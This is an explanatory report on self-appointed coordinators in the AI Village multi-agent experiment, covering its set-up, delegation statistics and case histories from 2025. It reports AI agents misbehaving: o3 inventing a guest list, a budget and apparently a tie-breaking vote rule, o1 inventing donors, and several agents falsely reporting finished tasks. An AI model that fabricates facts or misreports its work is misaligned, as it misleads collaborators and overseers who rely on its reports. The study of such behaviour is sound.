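# Self-appointed coordinators among frontier models in the AI Village experiment

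## How the AI Village works and what counts as a self-appointed coordinator

The AI Village is a public experiment in which language models from competing developers work alongside one another, for months at a stretch, on real-world goals such as raising money for charity, holding an event in a San Francisco park, selling merchandise and reducing global poverty. Each model runs as an agent that can act using its own computer, email and other accounts. It also keeps a memory file that it writes for itself and shares a group chat with the other agents. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs the experiment and streams it on a website, where anyone can watch the agents' screens and read their chat.

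According to published descriptions, no agent starts out with authority over another, but some take it anyway. The project's blog, AI Village, reported in August 2026 that certain models "appoint themselves the leader". It named the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 as the bossiest and Sol, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, as the least bossy. It added that the tendency does not track how capable or well aligned a model otherwise is. To judge these claims, readers need to know what the agents see when they act, who else can give them orders, and what makes an agent a leader.

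### Origin and growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the forecast *AI 2027*, pitched the project to Sage in August 2024, and in *My pitch for the AI Village* he calls it in significant part his own idea. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, he proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal in its own way, and streaming the process. AI Digest built a smaller version, in which four agents shared one goal. The shared goal matters more for leadership than the smaller number, because agents with separate goals have little work to divide, while agents that must pick one charity and raise as much money as they can for it have to settle who does what.

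The Village opened on 2 April 2025, according to the day count in AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, an export of the experiment's records for researchers. *How the AI Village works*, by the project's founder, Adam Binksmith, gives 1 April. The first four agents were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The staff have since added most new frontier models as they came out and have seldom retired old ones. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes two of the exceptions: Grok 4, which could not use the tools, and OpenAI's o3, which the staff removed after it had spent months spreading false information among the other agents. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the daily runs, counted 27 agents in 2026.

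The conditions under which an agent might try to organize the others changed along the way:

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Public in the chat | Chat rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April to 17 July 2025 | 4 | 2 | Yes, until about July | One |
| 18 July to 21 October 2025 | 4, then 7 from 18 August | 3 | No (but see below) | One |
| 22 October 2025 to 26 June 2026 | About 10 by the end of 2025, over 15 by June 2026 | 4 | No | One, then often two in 2026 |
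| From 29 June 2026 | 27 by August | 8 | No | Often two |

The dates for the three-hour and four-hour days come from AI Digest's timeline, and the staff announced the eight-hour day in their opening message for AI Digest's *Compete to be the best AI Assistant!* (2026). The date when the chat closed to the public is less certain. Tekofsky places it midway through the merchandise contest, which ran from 26 June to 15 July 2025, while Binksmith writes that viewers could post from April to August. Cases from late July and August 2025 therefore need to be checked for human messages before an agent is credited with acting on its own initiative. Since August 2026 at the latest, the staff have also run a side Village of 11 agents that is open to humans.

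The number of possible lines of command grows much faster than the number of agents, since four agents form six pairs and 27 form 351. The staff partly offset this in 2026 by splitting the chat into two rooms. #best usually holds the most capable model from each of the leading developers plus the best open-source model, and #rest holds everyone else. Binksmith explains the split as a way to watch the newest models without distraction from the older ones and to compare the two groups. The split also means that an agent that tries to coordinate others will mostly coordinate those in its own room.

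### One turn of an agent

A program on the Village server calls each agent's model repeatedly, and the agent thinks only during these calls. Every call goes through the same steps, which Binksmith describes as follows.

1. The server assembles a prompt. It begins with text by the staff about the agent's situation, its tools and the current goal. Then comes the agent's own memory file, and after that the latest events: recent chat messages from the other agents, and the agent's own recent actions along with its thoughts as it took them.
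2. The model replies by choosing one action, such as a click, some typed text, a command, or a message to the chat.
3. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot of the agent's computer, and sends the model a new prompt that includes it.
4. After about 40 actions the server prompts the agent to consolidate. The agent writes down whatever it wants to keep, the server adds this to the end of the memory file, and a new session begins with the updated file and none of the old detail.
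5. If the file has outgrown its maximum length, the agent must rewrite it in a shorter form.

The compressed memory file must meet a minimum length, so that an agent cannot wipe out its past by careless summarizing. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) describes a day that the staff devoted to memory, when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to halve its file and got an error message saying the file had to be at least 7,500 characters. The routine was simpler in the early months. In a mid-2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, Binksmith said he believed that agents could add a line after each chat message or computer session, and that they compressed the file when it got too long.

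Because of this cycle, an agent that was handing out tasks at action 39 will know about it at action 41 only if it wrote that down, or if another agent's message or a shared document brings it up again. One memory file that AI Digest makes public, dated 29 May 2026, contains such a note. It belongs to a temporary agent that others in the Village had fine-tuned to lead them, so its role was formal, not self-appointed. The file opens with the agent's identity as leader, lists the other agents in its room, and records their unanimous agreement to follow its direction. It then describes for pages which agent delivered which piece of a software project, and lists "assigned modules to team members, coordinated integration" among the agent's own contributions. The agent would read all this at its next session before any new chat message. But an agent that nobody chose can write itself the same kind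 of note.

Compression probably makes such notes more definite. Kozobarich observes that conclusions tend to survive repeated summarizing while the doubts and reasoning around them drop out, and she quotes DeepSeek-V3.2 as saying of the result, "I will read my own memory and I will believe it." An offer to keep track of a spreadsheet for the afternoon could thus become a standing duty. Persistent memory also limits what the Village can show about models in general. Tekofsky points out that each model has only one persistent instance with one memory, so a habit may belong to the model or may have grown out of that instance's particular history. Either could explain why one agent keeps taking charge.

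### What the prompt says about rank

AI Digest has not published the system prompt, the standing text that its staff write for the agents, so outsiders know its contents only from the staff's descriptions. According to the dataset notes, vetted researchers may receive the exact prompts separately. The staff mention the agent's situation, its tools, the current goal, a helpdesk address, and a rule that agents must ask for approval before they contact real people. They mention no manager, rank or standing division of labor. Binksmith adds that the set-up is much the same for all agents, apart from small technical reminders for some models, such as an instruction to Gemini agents to make at most one tool call per reply.

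That is fairly good evidence that no agent holds a rank by default, though a description of the prompt is weaker evidence than the prompt itself. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that the early agents became very keen on writing Google Docs, which he suspected was because the prompt mentioned them. A stray line about coordination might have a similar effect, and ruling out such a line would require the full text.

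DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception because it cannot process images, so the staff gave it only a command line and no view of a screen. Binksmith notes that it sometimes has to ask other agents to do tasks in a graphical interface. Some of what looks like bossiness in this agent may therefore be a need for help. Nobody appears to have measured the size of this possible effect, but it makes counts of which models direct the others harder to interpret.

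When the staff want agents to have roles, they assign them openly through the goal. For the assistant contest of June 2026, their opening message named the agent that would play a human client each day and set tasks for the other three. The dataset also contains individual goals, each of which appears in only one agent's prompt, below the goal for the whole Village. The staff can use either kind of goal to make an agent a boss. Otherwise they say little. Binksmith reported in June 2026, when the Village ran 20 hours a week, that they typically sent one message to start a goal and perhaps one to four more to steer it.

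No agent in the chat ranks above the others, and several features of the set-up encourage agents to start coordinating. Agents often duplicate work. In the first season, Tekofsky reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was failing to set up a fundraising page while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was succeeding at the same job, and the agents also duplicated the work of tracking the money. Each agent has its own computer and can't see another's files unless someone shares them, and sharing often failed. The agents did not discover until day 35 that they weren't all using the same machine. An agent that keeps a list of who is doing what is therefore useful to the others. Each agent's chat messages also appear in the other agents' prompts, close to the goal and the memory file, and developers have trained these models to carry out instructions in text. AI Village describes the agents' resistance to one another's instructions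 as hard to predict. They sometimes doubt or refuse what another agent tells them to do, but they often accept a task for no clear reason, so an agent that starts issuing instructions has a fair chance that somebody will follow them. When GPT-5.5 proposed an inadequate specification for the leader that the agents were about to fine-tune, Claude Opus 4.7 agreed at once and built on it.

### Three tests

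An agent counts as a self-appointed coordinator when it claims or performs a coordinating role that nobody assigned to it, and other agents act on its directions. The label applies only to a particular stretch of work, so a model that ran one project may have followed another agent's directions on the next.

An agent acts as a coordinator when it assigns tasks, sets procedures for others to follow, or rules on disputes, whether or not it has a title. Being busy, skilled or talkative is not enough, because an agent can do most of the work itself without directing others.

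Establishing that nobody assigned the role requires checking the staff's opening message, any individual goal, any vote, and, for the months when viewers could write in the chat, what the viewers were asking for. Votes can be hard to interpret. The host of The Cognitive Revolution describes a tied vote for "ops lead" in which o3 produced a policy that broke the tie in its own favor. The host could not say whether o3 had made the policy up deliberately or hallucinated it. If no such policy existed, o3 should count as self-appointed despite the vote. If the other agents knew the policy and still accepted the outcome, the case looks more like an ordinary election.

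Uptake, the third condition, is the hardest to verify. Agents praise each other's plans freely, so a reply of "great idea" is weak evidence. The other agent must then act on the plan, for example by changing the code, writing the page, or dropping its own plan. Timing matters too, since the agent may already have been doing what it was told to do. AI Digest warns users of the dataset that agents, especially older ones, misreport events, and advises checking their accounts against the screenshots. It also publishes daily summaries written by a language model, but that model does not see inside the computer sessions, and the staff recommend treating its summaries as secondary.

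An agent that announces itself as lead without being given the role, and posts a list of names and tasks, is only a candidate for self-appointed coordinator if the other agents ignore it. Its behavior is some evidence about its own disposition and almost none about how the group was organized. Real cases tend to be less clear. In the week of 29 June 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 promoted a campaign to get more of the Village's code projects to use continuous integration (automated checks that run whenever someone changes the code). According to the machine summary, the campaign reached its target of 50% coverage thanks to a script that added the checks in bulk. In the larger effort that grew out of it, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did most of the merging and bug-fixing while DeepSeek-V3.2 narrated the work. GLM-5.2, a newcomer, repaired real faults in the same system faster than the official campaign did.

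Whether DeepSeek-V3.2 was coordinating in that week depends on why the two GPT agents did the work. If they took up jobs because DeepSeek-V3.2 had asked them to, that counts as uptake, even if DeepSeek-V3.2 did little of the work itself. If they found the broken files themselves and DeepSeek-V3.2 then reported their repairs as progress in its campaign, it was closer to a commentator. The summary doesn't include enough detail to tell which happened, but the order of the chat messages and code changes could show it. A refusal is easier to classify. AI Village describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 declining to go along when DeepSeek-V3.2 tried to press a fictional performance metric on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That attempt fails for lack of uptake, regardless of what DeepSeek-V3.2 achieved elsewhere.

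It is also hard to classify an agent that has no title but makes a spreadsheet everyone depends on. Binksmith recounts in *Introducing the AI Village* that o1 made a comparison spreadsheet in the first week, while the agents were researching charities. The spreadsheet may have influenced their choice, but nothing in his account suggests that o1 told anyone to do anything. During the second goal, the event in the park, o3 claimed to have a contact list of 93 people, which did not exist. Every agent came to believe in it, and Tekofsky estimates that this wasted more than eight hours of work. Few instructions in the Village can have influenced so many agents for so long, but the others were relying on a false statement of fact, not following an order.

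The spreadsheet's owner becomes a coordinator, with or without a title, once it uses the document to set procedure by deciding which rows each agent must fill, setting a deadline, or rejecting entries that break the format. This definition leaves out some quiet forms of power, including the power to decide what the group believes. But under a looser one, every author of a popular file would be a coordinator, and o3's imaginary guest list would count as leadership.

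## Counts of which models direct the others

Every agent in the Village has a profile page on AI Digest's site with a chart titled "Directing", which shows how often the agent tells others to do something and how often others tell it. These charts are the closest thing to a measure of who takes charge. OpenAI's o3 in the spring of 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 in the first half of 2026 stand out, though neither had a formal role. Most of the others score within a few tenths of zero.

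### How the numbers work

The chart ranks agents by delegations per hour, with positive values for agents that direct others and negative values for agents that get directed. AI Digest does not print the formula, but it can be worked out from the totals further down each page: requests made minus requests received, divided by active hours. According to AI Digest's *o3*, o3 made 192 requests of other agents and received 51 from them in 520 active hours. That comes to 0.27 per hour, and the chart shows +0.3. The same calculation reproduces the values on four more profiles: AI Digest's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, *GPT-4.1*, *Claude Opus 4.1* and *Fine-Tuned Leader*, which covers the model that the agents trained to lead them in June 2026.

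Agents with a balance of 0.0 can behave very differently. AI Digest's *GPT-4o* shows an agent that gave no requests and received none, while Claude Opus 4.1 gave 31 and received 34. Because the balance is rounded, an agent could also give 24 more requests than it received over 500 hours and still show 0.0.

AI Digest's profiles do not explain what counts as a delegation, or what rule or model identifies them. A language model probably does the labeling, because AI Digest also reports whether the other agent agreed and followed through, which takes some reading comprehension to judge. Fine-Tuned Leader made 111 requests but sent only 70 messages, so a message that hands tasks to several agents probably counts several times. AI Digest's *o4-mini* describes an agent that spent its only day asking teammates for updates, for example asking o3 to "share your current focus, next steps, and any blockers".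 The chart shows one delegation for that agent, so most requests for a status report seem not to count.

If a message counts once for each agent it addresses, the same behavior produces a higher rate in a room of sixteen agents than in a group of four. Rates from 2026 are therefore not directly comparable with rates from 2025.

The period the chart covers also varies by page. AI Digest's *o1* includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, which joined eight days after o1 left, so its chart seems to run to the end of the goal that o1 was working on. For agents still active in 2026, the chart covers one chat room. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* gives that agent 21 messages an hour over its whole stay but 1.6 an hour in the chart for #rest. The same agent can therefore have several values, each correct for the period and agents it covers.

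The two room charts appear to stop in early July 2026, since they include GLM-5.2, which joined on 3 July (AI Digest, *GLM-5.2*), but not Kimi K3, which joined on 17 July (AI Digest, *Kimi K3*). They also leave out GPT-5.6 Sol, so AI Village must have used other evidence when it called Sol the least bossy model.

### Who directed in 2025

In the chart on o1's profile, which covers the charity fundraiser, only o3 gave clearly more instructions than it took, scoring +0.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 scored zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored −0.1, and GPT-4.1 scored −0.2.

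| Agent | Fundraiser, from April 2025 | Park event, to June 2025 | August to November 2025 | Whole of o3's stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | not yet present | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.2 |

During the event, o3 kept charge of venue logistics and the shared accounts, and it gave nearly one more instruction per hour than it received. By the autumn it had almost stopped directing other agents. Its weights had not changed, so something else must explain the drop. The goals had changed, and the video games the agents competed at in August left little work to hand out. According to the machine-generated summary on its profile, o3 also spent days 132 to 143 trying to scroll through a spreadsheet's version history. The staff had closed the chat to the public, added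 more agents, and changed the agents' software from time to time. The chart does not show how much each of these contributed to the drop.

The agents that took the most orders during the event also did much of the work. In *The AI Village in Numbers*, Tekofsky credits Claude Opus 4 with setting up much of the event and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with running most of the earlier fundraiser. The Claude agents may have been carrying out o3's directions, or they may have been doing their own work while o3 sent them requests.

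### Who directed in 2026

The next table gives each agent's balance in the two rooms, grouped by developer. The #rest values are the same in AI Digest's profiles of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The #best values come from its profile of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its profile of Claude Opus 4.7 gives the same #best values, except for +0.1 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

| Developer | #best | #rest |
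|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5 +0.2; Opus 4.8 +0.2; Opus 4.7 +0.4; Opus 4.6 0.0; Sonnet 5 +0.1; Sonnet 4.6 +0.1 | Opus 4.7 0.0; Opus 4.6 −0.1; Opus 4.5 +0.3; second Opus 4.5 −0.2; Sonnet 4.6 0.0; Sonnet 4.5 −0.2; Haiku 4.5 −0.7 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 0.0; GPT-5.4 0.0 | GPT-5.4 −0.2; GPT-5.2 +0.2; GPT-5.1 −0.1; GPT-5 −0.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash −0.4; Gemini 3.1 Pro −0.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro −0.6; Gemini 2.5 Pro −0.2 |
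| DeepSeek | none | DeepSeek-V4-Pro 0.0; DeepSeek-V3.2 +1.0 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 −0.5 | none |
| Z.ai | none | GLM-5.2 0.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 has more than three times the balance of the next agent in its room, which supports AI Village's description of it as the bossiest model. AI Digest does not separate DeepSeek-V3.2's orders from its requests for help, which it has to make because it cannot see a screen. Capability does not explain the ranking, since DeepSeek-V3.2 is older than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but directs other agents more than either of them does.

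DeepSeek-V3.2 has not always behaved this way. A chart ending in February 2026, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's profile, puts it at 0.0, an even balance. Within a few months, with the same weights, it had the highest score in #rest. Either its memory, the models around it or its projects changed, or the early chart averaged over too few hours to show the habit.

A low score may owe as much to an agent's roommates as to its own docility. Every request that one agent gives is a request that another receives, so within a closed group the balances, weighted by hours, add up to zero, and one very active director lowers everyone else's score. Five agents appear in both room charts, and all five score lower in #rest, where DeepSeek-V3.2 was handing out work, even though Fine-Tuned Leader, at +3.7, spent a week pushing down the others' scores in #best. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, goes from −0.1 in #best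 to −0.6 in #rest.

Among models from the same developer, Google's are the most alike. All of them score below zero in both rooms, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly positive in the autumn of 2025. Anthropic's models all score zero or above in #best, but in #rest they range from +0.3 to −0.7. OpenAI's models differ the most. In the spring 2025 chart on GPT-4.1's profile, o3 is at +0.8 and GPT-4.1 is at −0.3, at opposite ends of almost the same list. DeepSeek's two models also differ, though the newer one had only just joined.

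Six of the twelve agents in the #best chart are Claude models, which partly explains why a Claude model ranks near the top. Tekofsky raises the same problem about her own results. Half of the twelve models she studied came from OpenAI, and she calculates a 12.5% chance that OpenAI models would come first on any three measures by luck.

### One instance per model

Claude Opus 4.5 provides the Village's only check on whether a habit comes from the model or from one copy's history. The staff ran a second copy in a version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to test whether the Village's own software was holding agents back. Binksmith reports that the two copies seemed about equally competent over four months.

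In #rest the two copies nevertheless stand at +0.3 and −0.2, a gap of half a delegation per hour, which is wider than the gap between most pairs of different models in the room. The comparison is imperfect because the copies differ in software as well as memory, and the earlier chart on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's profile has them only 0.1 apart. But if two copies of one model can differ this much, a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 between two models is very weak evidence about either. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 leads its nearest rival in #rest by more than that.

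Running several copies of each model from the same starting point, with the same goals and different companions, would separate the effect of the model from the effect of its history, but the Village was not designed for this.

### Talking and directing

The agents' totals from 2025 suggest that the differences in the charts don't arise simply because some agents talked more and so had more chances to give orders. During its stay, o3 sent 7,357 messages in 520 hours, about 14 an hour, and made 192 requests. GPT-4o talked at nearly the same rate, sending 237 messages in 18 hours, about 13 an hour, but made no requests. GPT-4.1 sent 46 messages an hour, more than three times the rate of either, and made six requests in 2,948 messages. Most of its messages reported on its own compliance with procedures.

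Tekofsky analyzed the chat of the first 24 weeks, in which twelve agents ran for between 2 and 286 hours each. She counted words and messages but not delegations, scored sentiment with two standard word lists, and compared vocabulary, sentence length, contractions, emojis and slang. She found that o3 had an unusually rich vocabulary for the amount it said, and noted its victories in the Village's debates and in games of Diplomacy. She attributes the differences in chattiness mostly to the speed of each developer's interface and to the Village's software, not to any decision by the models, so messages per hour are a poor guide to an agent's disposition.

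Agents in 2026 talk far less. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 5* and *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* give between two and three messages an hour, and Kimi K3 sent 216 messages in 541 hours. In #rest, DeepSeek-V3.2 talked the most, at 16.8 messages an hour, and also directed the most. In #best, GPT-5.4 sent the most messages but had a balance of about zero.

Counting requests per message instead of per hour changes the ranking. If each request took one message, one in 38 of o3's messages contained a request, compared with about one in 12 of Claude Opus 4.7's, although Opus 4.7 made only about a quarter as many requests per hour. An agent that seldom speaks but often makes requests when it does may seem bossier to its colleagues than its hourly rate suggests.

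### Agreement and follow-through

The hourly balance does not measure uptake, but AI Digest gives separate uptake figures under an "org chart". The chart puts frequent directors at the top and draws an arrow from each agent to those it directs. Clicking an arrow shows examples. The figures below the chart cover requests in both directions.

| Agent | Requests given | Others followed through | Requests received | It followed through |
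|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 192 | 71% | 51 | 82% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 | 79% | 116 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31 | 77% | 34 | 74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 100% | 24 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 86% | 450 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35 | 83% | 93 | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 191 | 92% | 224 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 119 | 89% | 332 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95 | 88% | 74 | 84% |
| Fine-Tuned Leader | 111 | 99% | 12 | 33% |

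Agents almost never refuse requests. When these ten asked for something, the others agreed at least 94% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the more reluctant recipients, still agreed to 87% of requests. Because agreement is so common, follow-through is a more useful measure of who has authority.

By that measure o3 was the least successful director in the table, with about 56 of its 192 requests not carried out. This does not make it a weak leader relative to its contemporaries, because all the agents of 2025 were worse at finishing things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.1 had 79% and 77% of their requests carried out, while the agents still active in 2026 had between 83% and 92%. Fine-Tuned Leader had 99%, in a week when the goal included an instruction for the others to follow their leader.

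Some agents also stand out in the totals but not in the balance. GPT-5.1 made 191 requests, one fewer than o3, and got more of them carried out, but it received more requests than it made and took three times as many hours as o3. On the chart for #rest it looks like a mild follower.

AI Digest does not explain how it decides that an agent has followed through. If its labeling model reads only the chat, an agent that falsely reports a finished task will count as having obeyed. *AI Village* agents do make such reports. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outside account of one confusing day in the Village, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer a reader's question on its own blog and claimed to have mentioned the question earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 had mentioned the question, which was on Opus 4.5's blog. Sonnet 4.5 could not find the comment and announced its fourth "false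 completion".

The figures also count a foolish instruction the same as a sensible one if others obey it. According to the machine summary on its profile, GPT-4.1 once posted essentially the same message more than 40 times in half an hour, confirming that it was holding off because o3 had locked some email drafts. A follow-through rate would count that as perfect obedience. The rate also cannot show whether the instructed agent was about to do the job anyway, and it does not distinguish agents that took charge by themselves from those given the role by a vote, the staff or, in 2025, a viewer.

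### What each kind of record is worth

Checking these counts requires the underlying records, most of which are in AI Digest's dataset. Researchers must apply for access, and staff review each application by hand. The dataset holds about 123,000 chat messages, 1.14 million steps of computer use, 165,000 memory entries, and 800 machine-generated summaries. AI Digest's list of files includes no table of delegations, so outside researchers would need to identify the delegations themselves, which would at least produce a definition that others could inspect.

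Chat messages are the best evidence of who told whom to do what. Each has a speaker, a room and a time, and the activity log separates human messages from agents' messages, so a researcher can check whether a viewer had asked for something before an agent began to organize it. Chat is much weaker evidence of what happened next than the computer-use steps, which record the action taken, the output and a screenshot.

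The same steps include the messages the model produced while acting, which may show why it took up a task. If a developer releases only a summary of its model's reasoning, the record contains at most that summary of the reasoning.

An agent's memory file shows how the agent understood its own role, but it can be wrong about simple facts. Claude Opus 4.1 recorded at its retirement that it had served 355 hours across 241 days, but it had joined on day 139, and AI Digest counts 278 active hours. o3 recorded 587 hours where AI Digest counts 520, and with o3's figure, its balance would round to +0.2 instead of +0.3. Another agent's record is better evidence of a role. GPT-4.1's memory lists o3 as the owner of venue and logistics, so at least one colleague had accepted the arrangement.

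Machine summaries are the least reliable source. The one for GPT-4o says it continued "through Day 190", though it left after about two weeks. The summaries also use words like "organize" and "self-appointed" loosely, treating the way an agent talked as a position of authority. The summary in AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes an agent that arrived "ready to organize", but it began by creating a document, and its balance is zero on every chart that lists it. GPT-4.1's summary calls it the Village's "self-appointed Chief Compliance Officer", yet it received four times as many requests as it made.

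The Village's code is not public, but the dataset includes a dated log of changes to the prompts, tools, memory system and roster. AI Digest asks researchers to read the log before drawing conclusions about trends, so the fall in o3's balance and the rise in DeepSeek-V3.2's both need checking against it.

Outside work on the data has so far mostly addressed other questions. AI Digest offers grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for studying the data, has announced the winners of a hackathon, and has published a guest post on Gemini 2.5 Pro as a case of compounding misalignment. The work closest to leadership is a post on persuasion by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have the highest balance and one of the lower balances in #rest, respectively. None of these titles refers to delegation. The questions Binksmith suggests to researchers include how cooperativeness varies over time and which agents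 most exaggerate their successes.

The Village staff gave Claude Fable 5.1 the goal of writing a safety paper and maximizing its citations. According to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1*, it chose to search 17 months of the agents' records for cases in which an agent claimed to have done something and the command log showed otherwise. The agents it studied also reviewed the paper. A sound measure of follow-through would need to compare claims with commands in this way, though the paper is about agents' honesty about their own work, not their obedience to others.

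## Organizers while the public could write in the chat, April to July 2025

From April to mid-July 2025, the Village's agents worked on a charity fundraiser, an event in a San Francisco park, and a contest to sell merchandise. Viewers could post in the chat for most of that time, so an agent that took charge may have been acting on a viewer's suggestion. Several agents tried to organize the others, but only OpenAI's o3 made it a lasting role. It joined on day 15, later gave itself the title of operations lead, and kept it until a June survey favored a different arrangement.

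### The charity fundraiser, 2 April to 9 May

The agents' first goal was to choose a charity together and raise as much money as they could for it. On the first day they picked Helen Keller International, which provides vitamin A supplements, and they later added Malaria Consortium for donors in the EU. By day 38 they had raised $1,481 for the first and $503 for the second, or $1,984 in all.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought in most of that money. Tekofsky recounts that it opened the first donation page on the fundraising site JustGiving, created a Twitter account and kept posting on it, hosted a question-and-answer session, sent a press release, and wrote a post for the Effective Altruism Forum. It was also the only agent that stayed for the whole goal. The staff replaced the other three, and each newcomer had to learn the project from scratch. Sonnet led in the sense that much of the campaign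 ran through pages and accounts it had set up, but it does not count as a coordinator, because Tekofsky does not describe it assigning work to anyone and it received slightly more requests than it made.

The agents did openly divide one job, splitting the social media platforms among themselves. Tekofsky does not credit the plan to any agent. o1 took Reddit and tried to collect upvotes on its comments so that it could later post in the relevant forums, but Reddit suspended it as a bot first. Only Sonnet kept a campaign going on its platform, so the division of labor had little effect on the result.

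o1 also offered to organize something itself. It wrote in the chat that it was waiting for the two Claude agents to finish researching a fundraising platform and the wording of appeals, and added, "Once they return with updates, I'll coordinate next steps and wrap this all up." It never did wrap it up, and the staff replaced it on 16 April. AI Digest counts a single request from o1 to another agent in its entire stay. By "coordinate" it seems to have meant combining two colleagues' findings into one plan.

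o1 also invented contacts, as o3 would do on a larger scale two months later. When Binksmith asked it about the fundraising strategy and its "major donors", o1 described three philanthropists and a family foundation. None of them existed, and when viewers or staff expressed doubt, it answered that it was not at liberty to confirm any identities. AI Digest does not report any other agent going looking for these donors.

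GPT-4.1, which joined on 15 April, took on the reporting part of a manager's job, but according to Tekofsky its reports on what the other agents were doing were incorrect. The agents could not see one another's screens, so an agent that read a false report that a job was finished would have no reason to do it. GPT-4.1 gave the other agents fewer instructions than it received from them. It also took on tasks that it then abandoned, such as creating a Twitter account, and wrote many Google Docs that nobody used. The staff eventually prompted it to go to sleep.

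### How o3 became the keeper of the shared files

Accounts of o3's first weeks differ. Tekofsky calls o3 the fundraiser's artist because it specialized in making images for the other models with Canva and ChatGPT. According to the machine-generated summary on AI Digest's profile of o3, written months later, o3 worked on infrastructure from the start and set up the donation tracker and the Google Forms. o3 may have done both, or the summary's description of April may reflect o3's later reputation.

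The last day of the fundraiser partly supports the second account. According to AI Digest's machine summary of the goal, with less than three hours to go, nobody could open the shared coordination documents. The agents could also no longer use either Twitter account, and only o3 could see its own Google Sheets. The agents ended up posting everything in the chat, with o3 copying out updates by hand.

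For weeks, agents had been setting files so that anyone with the link could open them, but their colleagues still got a "Page Not Found" error. When only one agent can open a file, the others have to ask that agent what is in it or take its word. o3 may therefore have gained some of its early influence without claiming any authority, because it kept records that the others needed and could not read. In the park event that followed, o3's main task was to find a venue.

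All the early agents, not just o3, liked to write plans, trackers and reports. Binksmith told The Cognitive Revolution that he once pointed out in the chat how inefficient it was for the agents to send each other Google Docs when they could type to one another. They responded by banning Google Docs, then began writing documents in LibreOffice, an office program on their own computers, which made sharing even harder. Who gave instructions and who acted on them is therefore better evidence of who was coordinating in these months than who produced paperwork.

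### The park event, 16 May to 18 June

The agents chose their second goal themselves. They wanted to write an interactive story, but the staff suggested that this was a little modest for a team of frontier models, so the agents combined it with an idea from Twitter for a gathering of 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they began work on every part of the event within hours. AI Digest does not mention a vote or a formal assignment of tasks at this stage.

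| Agent | What it took on | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (left on 22 May) | The story, *Resonance*, written in the chat | The agents used it at the event |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Slides, sign-up form, publicity on Twitter | Its tweet found the volunteer who hosted the event |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artwork | Almost none of it reached the others, and none reached the slides |
| o3 | Budget and venue | It invented the budget and sent one email to a venue |
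| Claude Opus 4 (joined on 23 May) | Venue emails, backup plans | It also checked the sign-ups and corrected a slide during the event |

Finding a venue was o3's main task, and the search held up the event for more than three weeks. Over 26 days, o3 emailed venues once, Sonnet three times, and Opus, which joined a week into the goal, four times. The agents also spent time ranking expensive rooms in spreadsheets, based on a nonexistent budget that Binksmith remembers as $2,000. Sonnet negotiated with one venue by email before finding out that it cost $7,500.

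Opus then proposed a free room at the Oakland library. When the library did not answer, Opus concluded that somebody would have to phone and recognized that none of the agents could. Sonnet emailed the staff to ask whether a human could make the call, while o3 insisted that it was the team's caller and was handling everything. Sonnet asked for a human anyway. A viewer offered to phone, then noticed that the agents could book the room online.

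According to the machine summary in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, Binksmith told the agents on 10 June to stop working on venues, pick a public park, and concentrate on getting people to come. o3 immediately chose Dolores Park, and the others went along with it. This was probably o3's most useful decision as an organizer, and it followed a staff instruction.

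OpenAI's o4-mini replaced GPT-4.1 on 22 May and started coordinating the venue search on its first day. It also announced that the story was about 4,500 words long, though it had never opened the story. Binksmith told it in the chat that it was making things up and that this would confuse the other agents. The staff replaced it with Claude Opus 4 the next day, and AI Digest does not report any agent acting on o4-mini's directions.

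On 18 June, 23 people came to Dolores Park. Larissa Schiavo, who had answered Sonnet's tweet, read the slides aloud, and the guests voted on how the story should continue. The staff suspect the venue search would have gone much better with one of the Claude agents in charge. They did not test this, though the Claude agents sent seven of the eight emails.

### The list of 93 people

Once the agents had a park, they needed guests. o3 told the others about a mailing list of 93 people and a Slack group of alumni that it said it belonged to, but neither existed. All four agents spent the next four days looking for the list.

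The machine summary has the agents already referring to the list on 3 June, but the staff recap places its invention after the choice of the park on 10 June. The later date fits the four days of searching better. A search that began on Tuesday 10 June would have reached its fourth day on Friday 13 June, when Binksmith told the agents that one of them had hallucinated the sign-ups. The agents may also have mentioned the list in passing the week before and only started searching for it later.

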